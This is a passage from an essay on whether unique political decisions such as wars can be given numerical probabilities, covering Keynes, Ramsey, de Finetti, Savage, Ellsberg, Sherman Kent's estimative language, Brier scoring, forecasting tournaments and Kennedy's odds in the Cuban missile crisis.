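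Ludwig did not fully explain why choices in particular cannot have numerical probabilities, and his followers have disagreed about how to read him. *The Limits of Numerical Probability* reads him as accepting his brother Richard's theory and supplies the missing argument. Anyone who predicts what a person will do knows something about that person's values, knowledge and property. The predictor can use this to pick out the cases in which the act is more likely, so human acts fail Richard's second condition. Van den Hauwe disputes this reading because Ludwig defined even class probability by what people know, whereas Richard took probabilities to be facts about the world.

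The argument does not single out human choice on either reading. A champagne producer who notices a crack in a bottle knows something specific about that bottle, but bottles still have a breakage rate, and the producer puts cracked ones in a separate class. Astronomers know some of the factors that will decide whether an asteroid hits the Earth but not others, so the collision is a case in Ludwig's sense although nobody chooses it. His distinction depends on partial knowledge of a particular event, and human decisions are only one source of such events.

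In *On the Possibility of Assigning Probabilities to Singular Cases*, Crovelli (2009) objects to both brothers that bookmakers quote odds on boxing matches between men who have never fought each other, using their common opponents, injuries, ages and weights. As with football, the bookmakers' profits prove little, but the example shows that a forecaster can have evidence about a unique event. Bookmakers can also learn how much an injury matters from the results of thousands of fights, whereas people forecasting war in 1937 had far fewer past rearmaments to learn from.

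Wysocki and Block (2020), in their reply to Crovelli, *Crovelli on Probability*, base their objection more purely on free choice. They challenge Crovelli to state the probability that he will publish an answer to them. They claim that no such number would exist even if there were infinitely many universes and he answered in some of them, because he would decide freely in each one. But if he answered in three out of every ten universes, 30% would describe how often he did so, even though he chose freely each time. They add that these decisions, unlike coin tosses, would be far from identical, which returns to the objection about uniqueness.

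### Evidence too weak for a number

Keynes had a different reason. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), he treated probability as a logical relation between evidence and a conclusion, an early form of the evidential reading. He held that this relation has a numerical value only in special cases, and that two probabilities sometimes cannot even be ranked. For example, if the barometer is high but the clouds are black when someone sets out for a walk, he was prepared to argue that rain may be neither more likely than not, nor less likely than not, nor as likely as not.

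This differs from giving rain a probability of one half. A slightly darker cloud would make rain more likely than no rain if the two were exactly balanced, but may not make them comparable if they weren't already. An observer of Europe in 1937 who weighed rearmament against the memory of the last war might likewise have been unable to compare the probabilities of war and peace, and another week of news might not have changed that.

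Keynes's 1937 article treats uncertainty as a matter of degree. Roulette is not uncertain in his sense, life expectancy is slightly uncertain, and the weather is moderately so. His most uncertain examples are the prospect of a European war, the price of copper and the rate of interest in twenty years' time, the obsolescence of a new invention, and the position of private wealth-owners in 1970. About these, he wrote, "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever". All of these last examples depend partly on human decisions, but Keynes based his claim on the state of our knowledge, not on that dependence.

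Keynes objected mainly that the evidence could not justify a number. A diplomat who said in 1937 that the evidence made war 60% probable would have claimed more than it could support, but could still have reported feeling 60% confident. Keynes conceded that people have to act, and that they do their best to behave as if they had multiplied every advantage and disadvantage by its probability and added up the results. He thought this behaviour concealed their ignorance, while others saw it as a way to measure belief.

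### Reading beliefs from bets

Frank Ramsey answered Keynes's *Treatise* in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". He proposed to measure a belief by how far a person would act on it. He wrote that people bet all their lives, because anyone who goes to the station is betting that a train will run. On this view, a London family that bought a house in 1937 was betting in part on peace, whether or not anyone in the family had ever put a number on the chance of war.

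The simplest measure uses money. Galavotti's *Probability* gives the example of someone willing to lose 1 if a die does not show a three in order to gain 5 if it does, which expresses a credence of 1/6. A person with a credence of 40% in war by some date should regard 40 pounds as a fair price for a ticket that pays 100 pounds if war comes by then. But a hundred pounds means more to a poor person than to a rich one, so Ramsey instead used how much the person values each outcome, whether or not it is money.

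He began with something the person does not care about and thinks exactly as likely as not, such as the toss of a coin. If she is indifferent between *a* for certain and a toss that gives her *b* or *c*, then *a* lies halfway between *b* and *c* in value to her. Repeating the procedure gives a scale of values. Suppose she is then indifferent between *a* for certain and a prospect that gives her *b* if there is a war and *c* if there is not. Her credence in war is

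(*a* − *c*) / (*b* − *c*).

If a merchant is indifferent between a secure contract worth 40 to him and a speculative one worth 100 to him in war and 0 in peace, his credence in war is 40%. He needs no record of earlier wars to have this credence, and the war does not have to be random.

Bruno de Finetti independently developed a similar theory in Italy. He considered objective probability a useless notion and required only that a person's credences be coherent, meaning that they would not lead her to accept a set of bets that would lose her money whatever happened. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book.

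Suppose someone has a credence of 40% in war by a given date and 70% in no war by that date. She regards 40 pounds as a fair price for a ticket that pays 100 if there is a war, and 70 pounds as fair for one that pays 100 if there is not. If she buys both for 110 pounds, exactly one will pay, so she gets 100 back and loses 10 whatever happens. If her credences were 40% and 50% instead, a bookmaker could buy both tickets from her for 90 pounds and collect 100. With credences of *p* and *q*, she loses 100 × |*p* + *q* − 1| pounds, which is zero only when *p* and *q* add up to 1. Someone whose credences violate the other axioms can be made to lose through similar bets, but if her credences obey all the axioms, no finite set of such bets guarantees her a loss.

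The American statistician Leonard Savage gave a more general argument in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He did not begin with bookmakers or with numbers. He imagined a person who ranks acts, where an act leads to different consequences depending on the state of the world. His main assumptions about the ranking were:

- She can rank any two acts, and if she ranks *f* at least as high as *g* and *g* at least as high as *h*, she ranks *f* at least as high as *h*.
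- If two acts have the same consequences whenever some event happens, those shared consequences do not affect which act she prefers. Savage called this the sure-thing principle.
- How she ranks two consequences does not depend on the state of the world in which she gets them.
- Which of two events she would rather bet on does not depend on the size of the prize.
- She prefers some consequence to some other.
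- The possible states can be divided so finely that changing an act's consequence in any one of the parts would not reverse a definite preference.

From these assumptions, Savage derived exactly one probability function *P*, and a utility function *u* that is fixed except for its zero point and unit. If an act leads to consequence *c*₁ when event *E*₁ happens, to *c*₂ when *E*₂ happens, and so on, its expected utility is

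*P*(*E*₁)*u*(*c*₁) + *P*(*E*₂)*u*(*c*₂) + … + *P*(*E*ₙ)*u*(*c*ₙ),

and she prefers one act to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. The probabilities come out of the argument although none went in. Anyone whose preferences satisfy the assumptions acts as if she had a precise credence in a European war, even if she has never thought of a number.

This is a strong reply to the claim that the number has no meaning. It addresses the objection that the event is unique, since the theorem doesn't require events to be repeatable, and the objection that the event depends on a choice, since one person can bet on what another will decide. The prime minister who has to make the decision is a special case, because a large enough bet on war would give him a reason to start one. The price he would pay for the bet is therefore not a simple measure of what he expects to do.

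### What coherence leaves open

The theorem does not refute Keynes, because its first assumption, that a person can rank every pair of bets, excludes his position. Someone who cannot say whether rain is more likely than not may also be unable to rank some pairs of bets on it. De Finetti's method similarly assumes that a person can name one price at which they would either buy or sell a bet.

Suppose she will pay up to 20 pounds for the ticket on war, will sell it only for 50 or more, and prefers not to trade at prices in between. To be consistent, she must be willing to pay up to 50 for the ticket on no war and sell it only for 80 or more. A bookmaker who sells her both tickets gets at most 70 pounds and pays out 100, and one who buys both from her pays at least 130 and gets back 100. Her prices fit an imprecise probability of between 20% and 50%. No single number expresses her belief, but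 she can keep this range without being open to a Dutch book. That doesn't settle how she should use the range to make choices.

Precise credences can also be coherent but arbitrary. Dennis Lindley, a British statistician who defended this approach for much of his career, remarked that the theory is about coherence, not about being right or wrong. Wysocki and Block similarly object that Crovelli calls probabilities opinions but gives no method for arriving at them. A Dutch book would show that some of these opinions are irrational, but it would not help anyone choose between a 1% and a 99% credence in war.

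Defenders answer that evidence narrows the choice. Two analysts in the 1930s might ask whether a government has decided to go to war, one starting at 10% and the other at 50%. Both then learn something they consider four times as likely if the government has decided on war as if it has not. By Bayes' theorem, each multiplies the odds by four, so the first moves to about 31% and the second to 80%. After two more pieces of evidence of the same strength, each independent of the others given the government's intentions, they are at about 88% and 98%, and their starting points matter much less. Analysts who share a starting point, or prior, would agree at every step.

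De Finetti proved a more general result of this kind. Suppose a person thinks the order of a series of results makes no difference, only the number of each kind. He called such a series exchangeable. As she observes more of the series, her credence in the next result will normally approach the observed frequency. This explains, without assuming the coin has an objective probability, how people with different opinions about a bent coin come to agree after a few hundred tosses.

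The 1930s offered much weaker constraints. Few people would treat the decades of European history as exchangeable, since it matters a great deal whether a decade came before or after the Great War. The two analysts converge only because they agree about what each piece of evidence means. If one took rearmament as a sign of aggression and the other took it as a sign of fear, the same news could move their probabilities further apart. Shared priors would help, but Keynes could fairly ask what justifies them. Evidence did rule out some numbers, and by the summer of 1939 a credence of 1% in war was hard to defend, but it is much less clear that the evidence ever supported 40% over 50%.

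### A bet that nobody can collect

Betting prices are also a poor measure of belief when the event changes the value of the prize. Suppose a pound would be worth only half as much to someone in wartime, because of rationing and higher prices. Let her credence in war be *p*, and let *w* be the value of a pound in war as a fraction of its value in peace. If a ticket pays 100 pounds in war, the most she will pay for it is

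*x* = 100*pw* / (*pw* + 1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.4 and *w* = 1 this is 40 pounds, as before. With *w* = 0.5 it is 25 pounds, and a bookmaker would wrongly conclude that she thinks war 25% likely. Savage's third assumption excludes such cases by treating a consequence as equally good in every state. One can try to satisfy it by describing consequences more fully, as "100 pounds in wartime" or "100 pounds in peacetime", but then some of the acts his theory requires would give people "100 pounds in peacetime" during a war.

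Human extinction is the limiting case, where *w* = 0 because nobody would be left to spend the money. The formula then gives a price of zero for every credence below 1, so a person who is 90% sure that humanity will die out this century will pay no more for the ticket than a person who is 1% sure. Both should be glad to sell one at any price, since they would never have to pay the winner.

One solution is to pay the pessimist in advance. She receives 100 pounds now and repays 150 in thirty years if humanity still exists. Ignoring interest, the exchange favours her if her credence in extinction by then is above one third. But repaying 150 pounds after thirty years amounts to only about 1.4% interest a year, so someone with no fear of extinction might accept simply because the loan is cheap.

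Another solution drops the prize, so the person does not have to collect anything, and compares the event with draws from an urn, which Lindley used as his standard for measuring probability. The urn holds 100 balls, some of them red, and someone will draw one at random. The person says which she thinks is more probable, that the ball will be red or that humanity will die out by 2100. If there is one red ball, she may choose extinction, and if there are ten, she may choose the red ball. If she finds the two equally probable when there are three, her credence in extinction is 3%.

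The urn comparison gives the number a meaning but departs from Ramsey's original idea. He looked at choices because he doubted that people could measure their beliefs by inspecting their feelings, and the urn relies on what the person reports. She may answer 3% carelessly, whereas the risk of losing a bet would encourage her to take more care. For very small probabilities the urn would need millions of balls, which few people can picture. An interviewer can still test whether her answers are consistent, for instance by checking that she does not think extinction more probable than a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. But this tests only consistency, and her 3% needs the same support from evidence as any other credence.

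### Known and unknown urns

The urn method assumes that people treat a 3% credence about the world like a 3% chance in an urn. In 1921 Keynes noticed that two urns can differ in a way that probability does not capture. He compared an urn containing equal numbers of black and white balls with one containing them in unknown proportions. He thought the probability of drawing a white ball was one half for each. But the first judgment has more evidence behind it, which Keynes called more "weight".

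Daniel Ellsberg turned this difference into a challenge to Savage in his 1961 article *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. In one version, an urn contains 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black and yellow in an unknown mixture. Someone draws one ball at random, and the bets pay as follows.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60 balls) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
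| A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| C | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| D | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Most people prefer A to B, because they know that a third of the balls are red. Most also prefer D to C, because they know that two thirds are black or yellow. No set of credences fits both preferences. Preferring A to B implies that P(red) is greater than P(black). Preferring D to C implies that P(black) + P(yellow) is greater than P(red) + P(yellow), and so that P(black) is greater than P(red). The preferences also violate the sure-thing principle, because the two pairs differ only in what they pay if the ball is yellow, and that payment is the same for A and B and the same for C and D.

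Ellsberg questioned people informally rather than running a controlled experiment, but later laboratory experiments have repeatedly found the same pattern. Some people, including Savage himself by Ellsberg's account, refused to change these answers even after thinking about Savage's principle.

Howard Raiffa, an American decision theorist, argued that the preferences are nevertheless a mistake. Suppose a fair coin decides which bet you get. In the first arrangement, you get A on heads and D on tails. In the second, you get B on heads and C on tails. Someone who prefers A to B and D to C should prefer the first arrangement, since it gives them the bet they prefer whichever way the coin falls. But in the first arrangement, a red ball wins on heads, and a black or yellow ball wins on tails. In the second, a black ball wins on heads, and a red or yellow ball wins on tails. Each colour wins on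 only one side of the coin in both arrangements, so both give a one-half chance of winning 100 whatever is in the urn, and there is no reason to prefer either.

Ellsberg thought the preferences could be reasonable. A person who does not know the mixture may want to avoid a bet she would be certain to lose if there were no black balls, and may see no reason to treat her ignorance as a probability of one third. People may also be cautious because whoever filled the urn may know what is in it, just as someone who offers a bet on war may have spoken to a minister.

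The same dispute arises over a war. Suppose a woman would pay 50 pounds for a ticket that pays 100 if a fair coin lands heads, but only 35 for a similar ticket on war and 35 for one on no war. Her last two prices add up to only 70% if read as credences. If a seller offers her either ticket for 45 pounds, she will refuse both. Raiffa's argument suggests that she is wasting an opportunity, because she could toss a coin to decide which to buy and have an even chance of 100 pounds for 45. She can answer that once the coin has landed, she will hold a ticket on war or on peace and know no more about Europe than before. This explains her caution, but it does not show why it should matter whether the coin toss or the war comes first when she has to decide before either. Even if she is making a mistake, her price of 35 pounds is a poor guide to how probable she thinks war is, because it also reflects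 how little she thinks she knows.

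## Intelligence forecasts, from Yugoslavia in 1951 to forecasting tournaments

In March 1951, American intelligence officials considered whether the Soviet Union's satellites in eastern Europe would attack Yugoslavia, whose communist leaders had broken with Moscow. In a National Intelligence Estimate, meant to give senior policymakers the agreed view of the US intelligence agencies, they called an attack that year "a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the estimate, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the chairman, because he and his staff had taken it to mean much lower odds.

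Kent then asked the other members of the board, all of whom had agreed to the wording. As he recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20. He was writing 13 years later, but other evidence suggests the phrase was this ambiguous. In a survey published by the CIA, the most common reading of "serious possibility" was 60% among analysts and 70% among policy staff, and only about half of each group came within ten points of their group's most common answer.

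Such misunderstandings can have serious consequences. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes how, in 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff assessed a plan to overthrow Fidel Castro with a force of Cuban exiles. They privately put its chance of success at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance of success". Kennedy thought this meant the odds were good, and went on to authorise the Bay of Pigs invasion.

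Bunge would let a court call someone's guilt likely, but not put a number on it. The board similarly used words instead of a number for Yugoslavia, but its members could all give odds when Kent asked. Leaving out the number kept them from noticing that they disagreed, and it did not make their judgment any less subjective.

Giving numbers would have exposed the disagreement without resolving it. When estimates from people who have worked on the same evidence range from 20% to 80%, the evidence probably doesn't warrant any one figure. The main difficulty was that the analysts could not determine whether the Kremlin had decided to attack. The CIA's *Yugoslavia*, a briefing paper from later that spring, quotes them admitting this. Kent thought the Soviets either had decided and were hiding it, or had not yet decided, in which case the answer was "literally unknowable". He still thought the board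 should have given odds, because it had evidence such as the Soviet satellite states' military preparations and propaganda.

Kent also thought analysts should sometimes refuse to give odds. If they could say only that an important event was neither certain nor impossible, he wanted them to call it "possible", without a modifier. His reason, like Keynes's, was that the evidence was weak, not that the event depended on someone's choice. He complained that officials rarely accepted such refusals. If analysts said that nobody could estimate China's missile forces several years ahead, officials might reply that they would ask someone who knew less.

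For other cases, Kent and his colleague Max Foster made a table that tied phrases to numbers. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6 points, "probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12, and "probably not" meant 30%, give or take about 10. They started with eleven phrases but cut them to five because they thought intelligence data could not support finer distinctions. Kent never got the agencies to adopt the table, partly because colleagues he called "poets" opposed it. They thought a writer on such matters could convey only a general impression.

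### Scoring forecasts

No one attacked Yugoslavia in 1951. The Brier score is one way to compare the board members' forecasts. It is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. The member who thought an attack 20% likely would score 0.04, Kent about 0.42, and the member at 80% 0.64.

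But a single event is a poor test of forecasters, and judging them requires a long series of forecasts. An attack could have been 65% likely on the evidence available in March and still not have happened. Western governments were also discussing aid to Yugoslavia that spring, which may have helped to deter an attack.

Calibration and discrimination both matter in a series of forecasts. A forecaster is well calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often the events occur, so that about 70% of the events put at 70% happen. Discrimination is the ability to tell events that will happen from events that will not. Suppose four people forecast the same ten deliberate acts, such as a president ordering an air strike, a party leaving a coalition and a government expelling an ambassador. Four of the first five acts happen, and one of the last five does.

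| Forecaster | Forecast for each of the first five | Forecast for each of the other five | Calibration error | Discrimination | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 80% | 20% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Clara | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Ivan | 100% | 0% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Omar | 60% | 40% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

Ruth and Clara are both perfectly calibrated, but Clara's forecasts do not help anyone tell which acts to prepare for. Ivan and Omar distinguish between the acts as well as Ruth does, but Ivan is overconfident and Omar is underconfident. Here the two faults worsen their scores by the same amount.

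The columns fit together through a formula:

average Brier score = *b*(1 − *b*) − discrimination + calibration error,

where *b* is the share of all the events that happened, in this case one half. To find the calibration error, group the events by the probability the forecaster gave them, take the gap between that probability and the share of the group that happened, and average the squares of these gaps over all the events. Discrimination is the same kind of average, using the gap between each group's share and *b*. For Ruth, the formula gives 0.25 − 0.09 + 0 = 0.16.

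The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters expect the best score by reporting their true credence. If your credence is *q* and you report *r*, your expected score is

*q*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *q*)*r*² = (*r* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*),

which is lowest when *r* = *q*. Not every plausible rule works this way. Suppose the penalty were simply the size of the error, without squaring it. Someone 70% confident of an attack would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying so and only 0.30 for claiming to be certain, so the rule would reward exaggeration.

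### Why inaccurate credences can be worse than they need to be

The Brier score also gives a reason for credences to obey the axioms of probability. The person in the Dutch book example has credences of 0.4 in war and 0.7 in no war. She could replace them with 0.35 and 0.65. Adding the scores for the two statements gives the following totals.

| Credences in war and no war | Total score if war comes | Total score if it does not |
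|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| 0.35 and 0.65 | 0.845 | 0.245 |

The second pair does better whether or not war comes, so she can tell in advance that her original credences are less accurate than they could be. Her credences in war and in no war, *p* and *q*, are the coordinates of a point on a graph. The truth will be either (1, 0) or (0, 1), and her total score is the square of her distance from it. Credences that add up to 1 lie on the straight line between those two points. If hers are off the line, moving to the nearest point on it brings her closer to both ends and lowers her score by (*p* + *q* − 1)² / 2 whatever happens. De Finetti showed that the same reasoning extends to larger sets of statements.

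Unlike the Dutch book argument, this one doesn't require bets, so it also applies to a catastrophe after which nobody could collect. But it depends on how one measures accuracy. If the penalty were the unsquared error, both pairs would score 1.3 in war and 0.7 in peace, and she would have no reason to change. Defenders can answer that an unsquared penalty rewards exaggeration, which makes it a poor measure of accuracy.

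The argument works even if war isn't random. Like the Dutch book argument, though, it doesn't determine which coherent credences to have. We can only tell whether someone's credences are any good by comparing them with events.

### Testing forecasts of political events

The largest tests began in 2011, when the US government's Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) started a forecasting tournament between five university groups. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years of the winning group, the Good Judgment Project. The group had 2,246 participants at the start of the first year and 1,648 at the start of the second, all with at least a bachelor's degree. They gave probabilities for 199 political and economic outcomes, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office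 before 2012, and could revise them until each question closed.

The researchers assigned people at random to work alone or in teams, and to receive either no training or about 45 minutes of it. The training in probability taught people, for example, to look for reference classes and average several estimates. For the second year, the researchers put the top 2% of forecasters from the first year, whom they called superforecasters, into special teams.

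Mellers and colleagues used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2. Their figures are halved here to match the scale used above, where someone who always says 50% to yes-or-no questions scores 0.25. For questions open at least a month in the second year, untrained people working alone averaged 0.23 in the first week and 0.13 in the last. Superforecasters averaged about 0.13 in the first week and less than 0.04 in the last. Their results did not fall back towards the average in the second year, as they should have if the superforecasters had only been lucky in the first. Working together may have contributed to this, which can't be ruled out because nobody assigned ordinary forecasters to the special teams at random.

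The training results are easier to interpret because participants were randomly assigned to training. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% compared with the control group over four years of tournaments. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), which covers more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants in the first two years, found that individual skill was fairly consistent over time. Political knowledge, cognitive ability and open-mindedness all predicted skill.

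*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined forecasts by 15 Canadian government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa. From 2005 to 2011, the analysts attached numerical probabilities to forecasts in internal drafts, and their office removed the numbers before sending the reports to officials. One forecast was that either of two countries was very unlikely, at 1 in 10, to decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Outside experts worked out what had happened in each case.

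Across 1,514 forecasts, the average Brier score was 0.074. Someone who knew what share of the events would happen, and gave that share as every forecast, would have scored 0.240. The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Like Omar, they tended to be underconfident. Mandel and Barnes found that a simple correction, which turned forecasts of 75% into 90% and 25% into 10%, reduced the typical gap between the forecasts and how often the events happened from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. They chose and tested the correction on the same forecasts, so it might work less well on new ones.

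The Canadian analysts' score partly reflects which questions they chose to answer. No rival forecasters answered the same questions, so we cannot conclude from their score that the analysts were better than the volunteers. But they did well even on questions that the experts considered hard. One measure of discrimination is how often a randomly chosen event that happened had received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that did not. The analysts scored about 97% on easier questions and 91% on harder ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

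Mandel and Barnes also left out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because it was unclear whether the event had happened. When they gave these cases partial or neutral outcomes, the average score rose only to 0.090. Their later study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), converted the wording of 2,013 forecasts into numbers and again found good calibration, good discrimination and underconfidence.

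Converting words into numbers is risky unless an office has agreed what its words mean. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* criticises a comparison in which readers had to infer probabilities from American intelligence reports. Their inferences correlated strongly with their own personal forecasts, so the comparison may have measured the readers' accuracy as much as that of the reports. An agency that leaves out numbers therefore makes its work harder to check as well as to understand.

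### How many questions turned on a decision

Forecasters can get a good overall score without being good at forecasting leaders' decisions. IARPA's questions included whether China's economy would grow by a certain amount, who would win Russia's presidential election, and whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb. Of these, only the bomb test depended directly on a leader's order, while millions of people helped determine China's growth. Friedman and colleagues sorted the questions by region and topic, and Mandel and Barnes sorted theirs by difficulty, importance and time frame. Neither method separates leaders' decisions from other events.

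In 1988 and again in 1997, Philip Tetlock asked specialists and others to forecast whether particular countries, or in one case any terrorist group, would declare that they had nuclear weapons and prove it with a test explosion. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored the forecasts once 25 years had passed since the second round. All 42 questions, 21 from each round, were about whether leaders would choose to test and declare a weapon, although the outcomes also depended on whether their scientists could build one.

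Five of the 42 came true within 25 years. India accounted for one, and Pakistan and North Korea for two each because Tetlock had asked about them in both rounds. Averaged over forecasts for 5, 10 and 25 years, proliferation specialists had a Brier score of 0.034 and other forecasters had 0.057. Giving every question the overall rate would have scored nearly 0.08, and nobody could have known that rate in advance. So the specialists had useful information about which governments would go nuclear, even though those governments were choosing deliberately.

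The specialists' advantage did not extend to border changes. In 1997, Tetlock also asked whether secession, force or negotiation would change the borders of various states. Nine of the 40 changes he asked about happened within 25 years. Specialists scored 0.097 and others 0.092, which was not a significant difference. Both groups still did better than the overall rate, but their errors grew with time about two and a half times as fast as in the forecasts of nuclear proliferation.

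These results come from small groups, with 13 people in 1988, four of them proliferation specialists, and 34 in 1997. They had to answer quickly, in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. The scores also depend on how history turned out. Tetlock and colleagues tested other outcomes and found that the specialists' advantage would have grown if Iran had acquired a bomb before 2022, but disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

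### How precise the numbers can be

Keynes might have asked what evidence could support a 40% rather than a 50% probability of war. Friedman and colleagues tested whether such distinctions are meaningful, using 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 Good Judgment participants made on 380 questions from 2011 to 2015. They rounded each forecast to the middle of one of a few broad ranges and checked whether the forecasts became less accurate. If the finer distinctions had been noise, rounding should not have reduced accuracy.

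The table gives the median increase in the Brier score over the original forecasts. The seven phrases are those that the US Director of National Intelligence recommended in 2015, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The three levels correspond to low, moderate and high confidence. The two halves correspond to saying only that something is likely or unlikely.

| Forecasts rounded to | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
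|---|---|---|
| Seven phrases | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| Three levels | 7.3% | 54.7% |
| Two halves | 22.1% | 141.7% |

Rounding to two or three categories clearly lost information. Rounding to seven made ordinary forecasters only slightly less accurate, so Kent had good reason to worry about too many fine distinctions. The large percentage increases in superforecasters' Brier scores need careful interpretation, because those scores were so low to begin with. If a forecaster gives a 2% chance to an event that does not happen and rounding raises this to 7%, the Brier score becomes about twelve times as large but rises by less than 0.005.

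The calculation also assumes that readers know what range each phrase stands for, which Kent's colleagues did not, so the small losses are not a good defence of using words. On average, a superforecaster could usefully distinguish about 11 levels of probability. This suggests that the difference between 40% and 50% is meaningful, at least when a superforecaster makes the estimate, but it is little evidence that the difference between 41% and 42% is. The forecasts were also made, on average, only 76 days before the questions closed, so they do not show how precise forecasts could be over several years.

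### Forecasts that nobody believes

Computer programs can make these forecasts too. In October 2025, superforecasters still did better than the best language models on ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, although the models had overtaken the public. Stronger models have appeared since, so the gap may have closed. Many of the test's questions concern data such as share prices, so a high score would not by itself show that a model can forecast leaders' choices.

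It is unclear whether a language model that outputs "30%" has a degree of belief, but its forecasts can be scored in the same way as a person's. The corrected Canadian forecasts raise a similar question, since an analyst whose 75% was adjusted to 90% may never have been 90% confident. Mandel and Barnes note the doubt about whether adjusted numbers are still subjective probabilities. But if events with an adjusted forecast of 90% happen about 90% of the time, officials have a reason to use that figure even if nobody was that confident.

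### Bunge's answer to a good record

Bunge accepted frequencies, so he could accept all of these results. If a forecaster gives each of many possible attacks a 10% chance and one in ten happens, he could say that the 10% is a frequency in the forecaster's record. It does not follow that any particular government has a 10% probability of attacking. Tetlock and colleagues partly agree, since they say good calibration lets one interpret forecasts as probabilities in the frequentist sense.

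The example of Ruth and Clara gives this reply some force. Both are perfectly calibrated, but Ruth gave an air strike an 80% chance and Clara gave it 50%. If the strike had a single propensity, at most one of them stated it correctly, and we can't tell which from their calibration. If their forecasts are read as credences, they don't conflict, since Ruth and Clara may have had different information. Ruth's better discrimination shows that she made more use of what could be known.

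So a good record answers Bunge's complaint that credences are untestable, though it doesn't prove that single decisions have objective probabilities. If Ruth has kept up her record over hundreds of similar questions and now says that an air strike is 80% likely, an official has a good reason to prepare for one. But the official has to decide which questions are similar, which is the reference-class problem again, because Ruth might be well calibrated overall but overconfident about air strikes.

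Good forecasts also don't show that leaders act at random. Someone who knew everything relevant might give each act a probability of either 0 or 100% and have a perfect Brier score. The superforecasters moved closer to this as deadlines approached and more information came in. Their success is evidence that political decisions have causes that outsiders can partly detect, which fits Bunge's view that such decisions are links in causal chains. But it counts against his conclusion that nobody should quantify uncertainty about them.

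The evidence is weaker for rare or distant decisions. The 199 questions that Mellers and colleagues studied stayed open for an average of 102 days. Tetlock and colleagues looked much further ahead, but they deliberately chose subjects where between 5% and 25% of cases would change over 25 years. The scale they gave forecasters did not distinguish 1% from 0.1%, and checking such small numbers would take far more cases than they had. A good record on coalition votes and missile tests is therefore some reason to trust a forecaster about next month's air strike, but much less reason to trust the same person's 1% for a kind of attack that no government has ever ordered.

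## Nuclear war and the odds of a decision to use the weapons

No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but some leaders have had to judge how likely nuclear war was while deciding how much of that risk to accept. In October 1962, the United States found Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and President John F. Kennedy had to choose a response. His adviser and speechwriter Theodore Sorensen wrote in a 1965 biography that Kennedy put the odds of war "somewhere between one out of three and even" (33% to 50%).

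In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the Stanford engineer Martin Hellman (2022) compares Kennedy's odds with those of his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, who put the risk at 1 in 100. Kennedy's figure was for war, while Bundy's seems to have been for a nuclear exchange. Both estimates could be right only if a war had just a 2 or 3% chance of turning nuclear. That is hard to believe, because the Soviet forces in Cuba had battlefield nuclear weapons, though neither man knew it.

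The Harvard Gazette (2007) attributed Kennedy's estimate to historians judging in hindsight, which makes one participant's impression sound like a research finding.

### What Kennedy's number could mean

Other writers quote more of Sorensen's sentence, in which Kennedy later recalls the odds that the Soviets would go all the way to war. On that reading, Kennedy was estimating what Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, would do, rather than what he would do himself. But Khrushchev's choice would depend on what Kennedy did first. In a talk at the JFK Library (2007), Sorensen recalled that most of the advisers initially wanted an air strike. The Air Force expected to destroy about four fifths of the missiles. It said it would also have to bomb airfields and anti-aircraft sites, and that the army would then have to invade. Kennedy chose a naval blockade instead.

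Suppose, for illustration, that an air strike had a 60% probability of leading to war and a blockade 20%. An outsider who thought Kennedy equally likely to choose either would calculate

P(war) = 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%,

which lies within Kennedy's range. The 60% and the 20% are policy-conditional probabilities, meaning probabilities of an outcome given that someone adopts a particular policy. Kennedy needed figures like these to make his choice. The 40% was much less useful to him, because it would become 60% or 20% as soon as he made up his mind.

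### Whether deliberation crowds out prediction

Some philosophers think Kennedy could not even have had the 50% credence. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that a model of someone's decision should contain no probabilities for the acts the person is choosing between. Isaac Levi defended a similar view, and philosophers know the thesis by the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction".

One argument for it comes from betting. Suppose Kyburg's friend Sam is deciding whether to go to the cinema or stay at home, and going is worth 5 dollars more to him. Someone offers him a ticket that pays out if he stays at home. If it pays 4 dollars, he will go to the cinema anyway, so the ticket is worthless to him. If it pays 20, he will stay at home to collect, and he gains as long as the ticket costs less than 15. If it pays 100, he would pay up to 95 for it. If these prices, as shares of the prize, measured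 Sam's credence that he will stay at home, that credence would be 0, 75% or 95%, depending only on the size of the prize.

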